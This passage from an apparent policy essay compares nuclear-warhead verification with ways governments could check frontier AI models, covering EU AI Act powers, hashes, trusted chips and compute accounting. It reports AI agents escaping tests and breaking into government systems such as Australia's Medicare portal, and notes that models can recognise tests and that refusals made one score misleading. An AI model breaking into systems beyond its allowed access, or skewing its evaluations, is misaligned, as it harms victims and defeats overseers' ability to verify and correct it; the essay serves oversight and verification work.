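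The Act does not require an inspection or a statement from the visiting navy, and it does not define how sure the prime minister has to be. In practice, foreign ministry officials assess what each ship is capable of carrying (MFAT's *Diplomatic Clearances for Aircraft and Vessels*). They do this for every country's navy. A briefing for the prime minister applies the same test to INS Sumitra, an Indian patrol ship carrying a helicopter (MFAT's *OIA 28059 Diplomatic clearances under the Nuclear Free Zone Act*, 2022).

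Aircraft get a lighter check. The prime minister can approve whole categories of foreign military aircraft at once, and New Zealand has usually cleared nine categories a year in advance, according to MFAT's *OIA 29962 Military Aircraft Annual Clearance Maritime Surveillance* (2025). This saves work and helps in emergencies, but the prime minister approves a category without checking the individual aircraft that later land.

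American ships became much easier to judge in September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the Navy would remove its short-range nuclear weapons from surface ships. Public information was then enough to satisfy a prime minister that almost any American destroyer carried no nuclear weapons. Yet no American warship visited again until the destroyer USS Sampson came in November 2016. The long gap suggests that Washington had been protecting its policy, and its position with other allies, more than any secret about what was on board.

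New Zealanders could not check the decision to admit the Sampson. *USS Sampson and the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone* reports that O'Riley asked the prime minister how the decision was made and for any assurances about the ship, but the prime minister refused. The Act had moved the decision from Washington to Wellington, but the public still had to take it on trust and could not tell whether the prime minister had relied on New Zealand's own evidence or on a private American assurance.

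### What Brussels can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, similar power over AI developers. But while a warship needs the prime minister's approval before it can enter New Zealand, a developer can put a model on the European market without anyone's approval, and the Commission's AI Office can examine it afterwards.

The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the AI Office to first demand the records that a developer has to keep and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is obeying the law. If this information is insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate risks to the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

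The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets detailed rules for these evaluations and allows much deeper access than AISI normally gets. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the servers that run it, up to everything the developer's own employees can access. It can set a minimum connection speed so that a slow interface cannot spoil the tests. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the Commission's activity, which would stop the developer from collecting the test questions.

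The Commission can hire outside experts to do the work. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months, so it would have to weigh OpenAI's pilot agreements with Apollo and METR before appointing either. Developers do not choose the experts but can object to them.

An evaluation on these terms would be close to independent verification because the Commission would choose the tests and the testers, but the developer would still supply the file.

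A developer that refuses access, or gives false or incomplete answers, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In an emergency, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has found an apparent breach of the Act.

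### The first requests for information

The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. A few months earlier, it relied on companies to volunteer access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The other went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and how they monitor models already on the market.

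*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. The Commission was investigating both companies over incidents that summer in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

Lawyers told reporters that the Act may not cover these incidents, because the agents escaped during tests. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in "real world conditions". The companies could argue that they never meant the agents to leave the simulation, and the Commission could reply that the agents attacked real organisations. If the companies are right, the AI Office could examine a public model thoroughly but have no power over the internal version that did the damage.

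Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said on 9 November that all the companies had answered the first requests and that her staff were analysing the replies. Three days earlier, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

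The companies already had a legal duty to report such incidents, and Virkkunen said they had done so. But she told reporters that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Fining a company for incomplete answers cannot make it report a break-in it has not found.

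As of late November 2026, no evaluation of a model under Article 92 appears to be public. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter still urging EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations. Its signatories complained that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission may not have been ready to evaluate a frontier model, since in September it was still working on secure facilities for doing so, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

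### What Canberra could confirm about Medicare

Australia had no such powers when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare statistics portal in the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time. OpenAI emailed a warning in September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after documenting it. If an agency deletes its detailed logs after 90 days, a warning on day 83 leaves it a week to save them.

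OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public, where Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later. According to Information Age, the email described how the agent had made the server carry out instructions without a password. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. If the test file or a log entry for it still existed, Services Australia could check OpenAI's account against its own server.

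Once its testers had confirmed the security hole, the agency took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September. It could then search its own systems without OpenAI's help, but many of the important questions were about what had happened on OpenAI's side:

| Question | Evidence in Canberra | Evidence at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Could an outsider get into the portal? | The portal itself | A description of the method |
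| What did the agent read or change? | Server logs and files | The agent's step-by-step record |
| Why did it break in? | None | Its instructions and its reasoning |
| What happened to the data it retrieved? | None | Storage and training records |
| Did agents enter other government sites? | Each site's logs | Records of billions of agent runs |

If OpenAI shared its record of what the agent read, Canberra could compare it with its own, but it depended entirely on OpenAI to learn why the break-in happened. OpenAI's records apparently showed, for instance, that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

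The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI on 16 September for more context. The next day it helped arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for five days later. Nobody told Australia's AI Safety Institute until 19 September. Services Australia's security chief explained that his staff had concentrated on verification and containment. That focus was reasonable for a website vulnerability, but the institute's specialists might have known which of the agent's records to ask for.

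### What the parliamentary inquiry obtained

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon apologised and said OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

He also confirmed that agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and said that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide (Information Age). He said the company had waited to tell Australia because it wanted to understand the facts first, but that it would now notify victims immediately, even with partial information.

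Some evidence already suggested that OpenAI had changed. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitored models in real time during tests, and that the week before it had reported another break-in to the New South Wales government within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). New South Wales could confirm the time of that attack from its own logs, so the report was a better test of the company's promise than the apology.

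At the hearing, OpenAI gave public answers that it would be embarrassed to contradict later. Press accounts do not suggest that the committee obtained the agent's records, which an outside expert would need to check those answers. Anthropic also told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. The committee could not check that claim either, because Anthropic had searched its own records.

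The Australian government released the tabled emails and messages on 23 November at a senator's request. They are mainly evidence of what officials did after the warning arrived.

Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report such incidents, and Kwon said OpenAI would welcome one. Such a law could have brought the Medicare warning forward by several weeks, to August, when OpenAI documented the breach. It would not have helped in June or July, when OpenAI apparently had not noticed the breach. Europe's experience suggests that Australia should also ask for the right to inspect an agent's records after an incident. It could make that right a condition of government contracts while parliament works on the law.

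### Will holders stay away?

The usual objection to such conditions is that the holder will take its product elsewhere. The strongest example is New Zealand, which no American warship visited for more than 30 years. New Zealand had not needed the visits, but it suffered because the United States also withdrew training, intelligence and a promise of protection. A country that makes tough demands of an AI developer could lose the product itself, which its hospitals or army may already be using.

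AI companies have sometimes held products back from Europe. In July 2024, Meta said it would not offer its upcoming models that handle both images and text in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about half a year after American ones. European users were worse off in both cases, though the companies may have exaggerated the legal obstacles in order to get the rules changed.

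Italy got a better result in 2023. Its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. About four weeks later, OpenAI restored the service with clearer privacy information and an age check. But Italy had asked for changes that were easy to make and revealed no secrets.

The early evidence from the AI Act also favours the regulators. Most leading Western developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, with Meta the main exception (Euronews (2026)), and all the companies that received the first safety questions answered them. A developer would usually lose more by leaving the EU market than by paying a fine. If the company with a turnover of €20 billion makes 15% of its sales in the EU, leaving would cost it €3 billion a year, five times the maximum fine.

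But answering questions is much easier for a company than handing over weights. A developer might accept a fine, or delay a model's European launch, to avoid giving a government a copy that could leak. The rules allow the Commission to test the model on the developer's premises, which can reduce the fear of a leak. The Commission has not yet demanded weights, so nobody knows how developers would respond.

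Making no demands does not guarantee access either. In September, Britain had no law that could compel a developer to do anything, and AISI still did not get Mythos 5.1. In May, OpenAI and Anthropic were subject to the same European rules, but only OpenAI offered the Commission a model. When a reporter asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, its spokesman avoided the question.

The US government may be a bigger obstacle than the companies. Commission evaluators are usually foreign nationals under US law. If an order like Washington's June ban were in force when the AI Office asked for a model's weights, the developer could not lawfully comply with both. The Commission could enforce its rule by fining the developer or keeping the model off the European market, but like New Zealand in 1985, it still would not have the information it wanted.

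## Proving a claim without revealing the secret

A developer that cannot lawfully give its weights to the European Commission may still be able to prove something about them. The methods for doing this are designed to let the holder prove one fact, such as that a sealed container holds plutonium or that the model on sale is the one the testers examined, without disclosing anything else.

Most of the ideas for proving a claim without revealing the secret come from nuclear arms control. Treaties such as New START limit deployed weapons, which inspectors can check by counting missiles and bombers. A treaty that also covered warheads in storage or awaiting dismantlement would require inspectors to confirm that an object in a container was a warhead without learning how it worked.

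### A pretend bomb in Norway

Britain and Norway started working together on such inspections in 2007. In a working paper for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) describe this work as the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them to collaborate in this field. The treaty bars Britain from helping other countries build nuclear weapons and Norway from seeking such help, so the exercises could not involve real design information.

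The organisers invented two countries. Torland had ten "Odin" bombs left and invited Luvania, which had none, to watch it dismantle one. The Norwegians played Torland and the British played Luvania, so Britain, which had real secrets, did not have to host. A cobalt-60 source stood in for the bomb's plutonium.

During the main visit in June 2009, the hosts took away the inspectors' phones and watches, issued numbered notepads and read every note before it left the building. The inspectors searched the rooms with radiation monitors and then sealed them. They stuck glitter to each seal and photographed the random pattern, so that the hosts could not swap in a new seal overnight. The method worked well, but some seals peeled off the painted walls, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts' staff, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised.

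### A red light or a green one

Detailed radiation measurements of a warhead can reveal what it is made of. Engineers from the two countries therefore built an *information barrier*, a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or no. Its detector recorded the energies of the gamma rays coming through the container. Each radioactive material emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the software could check whether the declared material was there. The device showed a green light if the material was present and a red light if it was not, then deleted the data. The inspectors used the device four times and got a green light each time.

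The host fears that such a device is built to spy, storing or transmitting more than it shows. The inspector fears that the host, who usually keeps the device between inspections, has rigged it to show green for anything. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, call the host's check for spying *certification* and the inspector's check for rigging *authentication*. The two checks conflict because neither side wants to use a device to which the other has just had sole access.

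The British and Norwegian engineers designed the device jointly and built it in separate modules from ordinary commercial parts. Before an inspection, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module with a spare, and then take the original apart. If the host had rigged one of two seemingly identical modules, inspectors who examined one at random would have an even chance of finding it. After use, the inspectors could examine everything except the module that had processed the secret data. But in the 2009 exercise, the participants only pretended to authenticate the equipment.

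A later version of the barrier checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in real plutonium was above an agreed threshold, because weapons-grade plutonium contains relatively little plutonium-240. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a report by the two governments, describes tests in 2012 on samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. The engineers also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level language and once in code much closer to the binary, to see which was easier to authenticate. Britain's Huawei inspectors had the same difficulty with authentication when they compared rebuilt software with the delivered version. In 2015, the two governments still described the barrier as a research tool.

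### Was it a bomb to begin with?

The inspectors in the 2009 exercise reported high confidence that nobody had swapped the object at any point during dismantlement, but they could not confirm that it had been an Odin bomb in the first place. Torland had shown them some redacted documents with serial numbers and let a few of them see the casing. A host that wanted to keep its real bomb could have put plutonium in a convincing casing and got the same four green lights. The two governments called this the *initialisation problem* and had no technical solution to it.

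In December 2010 Britain and Norway held another exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, with Norway as the inspector. The hosts gave the Norwegians no building plans and would not say how the container was made, so the Norwegians could not judge whether the hosts could fool the radiation detector. They left without a workable inspection plan. The organisers had told the hosts to put security first and wait for requests, which probably exaggerated how unhelpful a willing host would be, though a cautious real host might well behave the same way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that a separate American-British exercise in 2010 and 2011 also showed how easily the two sides could lose confidence in the process.

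### Making every detector reach the same total

Another weakness of an information barrier that checks for plutonium is that, once the two sides agree on a threshold, the host knows exactly how much it can alter the object without failing the test. Comparing the object in detail with a genuine warhead is a stricter test, but the measurements then contain much more sensitive information.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to make the comparison without recording the secret. The method is based on an idea from cryptography called a *zero-knowledge proof*, a procedure that convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

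Their earlier paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the two buckets match in every pair, Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. He might find 752 marbles in both, but he cannot tell whether each bag held 40 or 90. If Alice had rigged one pair to hide a difference between the bags, Bob would have had a 90% chance of choosing that pair to count.

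In the warhead version, a beam of fast neutrons passes through the object and hits detectors behind it. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with the complement of the count it expects from a genuine warhead.

Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 5,000 counts per detector, the figure Glaser (2015) gives for the 2014 simulations. If a genuine warhead produces 1,800 counts at one position, the host preloads that detector with 3,200. At a position behind a denser part, where the warhead produces only 900, the host preloads 4,100. If the object is genuine, every detector finishes at about 5,000. The inspector knew this number in advance, so she learns nothing about the design.

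A host with a fake could try to adjust the preload. If the fake produced 2,300 counts at the first position, a preload of 2,700 would bring it to 5,000. But the host has to offer the detectors in pairs, and the inspector chooses which one goes behind the fake and which behind the reference warhead. If she happens to swap them, the totals come out wrong:

| Object | Preload | Counts from the object | Total |
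|---|---|---|---|
| Fake, with the preload meant for the reference | 3,200 | 2,300 | 5,500 |
| Reference, with the preload meant for the fake | 2,700 | 1,800 | 4,500 |

A host that cheats therefore has an even chance of escaping detection in each round. It would go undetected through five rounds about 3% of the time, so five rounds are enough for the 95% confidence given in Glaser's slides.

Even genuine items will not produce exactly 5,000 counts, because neutrons arrive at random. The typical variation is the square root of the expected count:

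$$\sqrt{5{,}000}\approx 71$$

This is about 1.4% of the total. A total of 5,500 differs from 5,000 by seven times that amount, so the inspector can be confident that something is wrong. If the fake differed from a real warhead by only 50 counts, she would need many more measurements to notice.

The random variation in the counts could itself reveal the secret. If the host preloaded exactly 3,200 counts every time, only the 1,800 counts from the warhead would vary, by about 42. An inspector who saw enough measurements could calculate the 1,800 from that variation. The preload therefore has to vary at random too, with a variance equal to its average, as the warhead counts do. Because the two counts are independent, their variances add up to 5,000 whatever the split, so the total varies by about 71 at every position.

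The secrecy holds only if the host is honest. If the object is a fake, the inspector sees how it differs from the reference and may learn something about the real design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat. Two genuine warheads may also differ slightly because of how they were made. In that case, the host can shuffle the detectors before anyone counts them, so the inspector may notice a difference but cannot tell where it is.

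### Choosing the reference warhead

The method proves only that two objects match, so a host that presented two identical fakes would pass. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) notes that every method of this type needs an authentic reference.

In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston suggest choosing the reference at random from weapons at a deployment site, such as a warhead on a missile that is ready for use. The host does not know which warhead the inspector will pick, so to be sure of handing her a dummy, it would have to fill its missiles with dummies. A state that relies on those missiles for its defence is very unlikely to do that. The two sides then have to seal the warhead and watch it until the comparison,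 using methods like those in the British-Norwegian exercises.

This is probably the best available answer to the initialisation problem, but it relies on a judgement about how states behave. It also fails for warhead types the host no longer deploys, which may be the first ones it wants to dismantle.

### What the experiments have shown

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, built a small version of the system at Princeton. Their detectors were tubes of gel full of tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, and the bubbles stay in the gel until someone counts them. The detectors contain no electronics that the host could rig or the inspector could bug.

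The "warhead" was a pattern of aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood. Seven detectors stood behind it, and the agreed total for each was about 1,200 bubbles. When the researchers tested an identical pattern, the totals varied no more than expected by chance. Of the four fakes they then tested, three stood out clearly: the mirror image of the pattern, a pattern with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was borderline. A genuine object would give a result that unusual about once in 77 tests, so inspectors would have needed to repeat the test or agree on a stricter limit.

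Philippe and colleagues also worked out what would happen with several objects. Suppose a host presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference, with nine preloads to match the fakes. The inspector assigns the ten sets of detectors at random, so there is a 10% chance that the one genuine preload goes to the reference, in which case all nine fakes pass. If she also has a 10% chance of missing a mismatch, the host escapes detection about 19% of the time. Repeating the inspection lowers this figure.

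The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. It is good evidence that the principle works but doesn't show much about how well the system would catch a carefully made fake warhead. In computer simulations, Glaser, Barak and Goldston replaced the tungsten in a test object with lead and found that 60 to 65 detectors were enough to detect the change more than 99% of the time, if the inspector accepted a 5% false-alarm rate.

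Other groups have tried to distinguish isotopes as well as shapes. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes placing a secret filter in the beam with the object, so the measurement reflects both. An inspector can still work out an upper limit on how much material the object contains, but the researchers calculate that a filter with one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make that limit too high to be useful. A more recent paper, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, says that nobody has yet fully worked out an optimal procedure despite decades of research.

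### Tying the tested model to the released one

AI models are files, which are much easier to compare than warheads. A *hash* is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from a file of any size. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and with a good formula, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The hash also reveals almost nothing about the model's weights, so a developer can safely publish it.

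Before the tests begin, the developer gives the ally the hash of the checkpoint it is supplying. The hash is a *commitment* because the developer cannot later switch files without changing the hash. The computer that runs the tests calculates the hash of the file it has loaded. After the release, the servers that answer the public do the same. If all three hashes match, the public is using the model that the ally tested.

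Developers can commit to other secrets in the same way. For example, OpenAI withheld its thresholds for "High" capability from METR. It could have hashed them together with a long random number, which would have prevented anyone from guessing them, and given METR the hash before the experiments. METR would not have learned the thresholds, but if OpenAI had later revealed them and the random number, METR could have confirmed that the thresholds had not changed.

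A hash allows no tolerance, unlike the neutron comparison. If a developer compresses the weights to make the model cheaper to run, the hash changes completely even if the model behaves almost as before. A more serious problem is that the hash of the weights still matches if the developer changes the model's standing instructions, its tools or the filters around it, and a model without its usual filters can be far more dangerous. The developer would have to include all of these in the commitment.

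The hash is also only as reliable as the computer that calculates it.

### Running an ally's tests on secret weights

Some AI chips have a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Nvidia offers this on some chips under the name Confidential Computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using such an environment to test a model and to show that the deployed weights are the same as the tested ones.

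The chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When it loads a program and a set of weights, it calculates their hashes and signs the hashes with the key. The developer supplies its encrypted weights, and the ally supplies its encrypted test questions. Both check the signature to confirm that the chip is running the program they agreed on before they release their decryption keys. The chip runs the test, outputs the agreed result and clears its memory. The ally never gets the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train its next model on them.

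This is an information barrier for software, and it raises the same two fears. The developer may worry that the test program will secretly transmit the weights. Limiting the output greatly reduces that risk, because a score from 0 to 300 can carry only about 8 bits, while a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits.

AISI searches the record of a model's actions for signs of cheating, but a tester who gets only a score cannot. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could do this kind of evaluation without disclosing the details. But they say this would require favourable developments in AI technology, and both sides would first have to agree that the system was trustworthy.

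The ally fears that the chip is rigged. The manufacturer would usually be American, so an ally checking an American developer would still be relying on an American company. The ally could reduce this risk by buying chips at random from ordinary stock and having its own engineers take some apart, much as the inspectors did with the information barrier's modules, but few countries could inspect such a complex chip. Anyone who extracted the manufacturer's key could also forge a signature for any model.

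Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They had rivals such as the United States and China in mind. The standard for allies could reasonably be lower, because an American developer has less reason to fear that Britain would attack the chip to steal its weights. A protected test would not necessarily solve the legal problem, though, because it might count as foreign access to the model under an order like Washington's June ban.

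### Accounting for the chips

An ally can use a hash to check that two copies of a model match, but not to rule out that the developer has another, more dangerous model. To do that, the ally would need to know what the developer's chips had been used for.

In *compute accounting*, the developer keeps a record of every large job its chips run, and the verifier checks enough of the record to show that too little computing time is left for a hidden job. A company with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the verifier can confirm 95% of them, 10.8 million are unexplained. That rules out a secret training run needing 50 million chip-hours, but not one needing only 5 million.

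The verifier can confirm an entry by repeating part of the job and checking whether the result matches. This requires a data centre that both sides trust, because the verifier would be handling the developer's code and data. Power meters, or devices that copy the traffic between chips, could show whether the chips were as busy as recorded.

The record does not cover small experiments or chips that the company has hidden or rented elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers used less computing power than eight high-end chips provide to develop about half of the new methods in two leading models. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small. An ally could therefore learn that a company had not trained a large new model, but not that it had stopped working on the methods for one.

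### What is ready and what is not

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses large numbers of AI chips. Three rely on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and national intelligence. The others rely on security features in the chips, devices that tap the connections between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Countries will probably be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

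| Method | How close it is to use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Could start immediately if the host let them in | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Need little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear | Baker and colleagues |
| Tests in a chip's protected area | Basic versions likely soon, perhaps not secure against a powerful state | Scher and Thiergart |
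| A secure processor added to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test one version | Scher and Thiergart |
| Connection taps and power sensors | Technical problems still unsolved | Baker and colleagues |
| Audits that can rule out serious deception by the developer | Not yet feasible in January 2026 | Brundage and colleagues |

Scher and Thiergart expected most of the methods they surveyed to need years of research. In November 2024 they estimated that the secure processor would take two years, which have now passed. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed designing and manufacturing suitable connection taps, which some versions of the processor would use, among the open problems.

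Governments have tested information barriers in exercises, and companies already use protected areas on chips for ordinary cybersecurity. But Baker and colleagues say that many AI verification technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, so governments probably don't yet rely on them to check an ally's claims about a model. They recommend pilot projects, including some with AI safety institutes. AISI could run one with an older model, whose weights a developer would be less afraid of losing.

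### Identical models and safe models

Matching a warhead to a reference is useful because the reference came off a working missile, so the inspector has good reason to think it is real. No AI model is universally known to be safe, so none can serve as a reference in the same way. If the released model matches the tested one, the ally can apply the test results to the released model, but any mistakes in those results will carry over. Current AI tests are often short, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. If a test missed a model's tendency to attack outside systems, a hash match would show only that the released model had the same tendency.

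Baker and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. An inspector might prove that a model scored below an agreed limit, but someone still has to work out whether such a score means the model is safe.

GPT-6 Astra's result on OpenAI's biology questions shows how a valid proof can mislead. A protected chip could have proved to every ally that the model scored well below the warning level, but this would have misled them because Astra refused to answer some of the questions. An ally would learn more from the same chip by writing its own questions and insisting on testing a version of the model that does not refuse.
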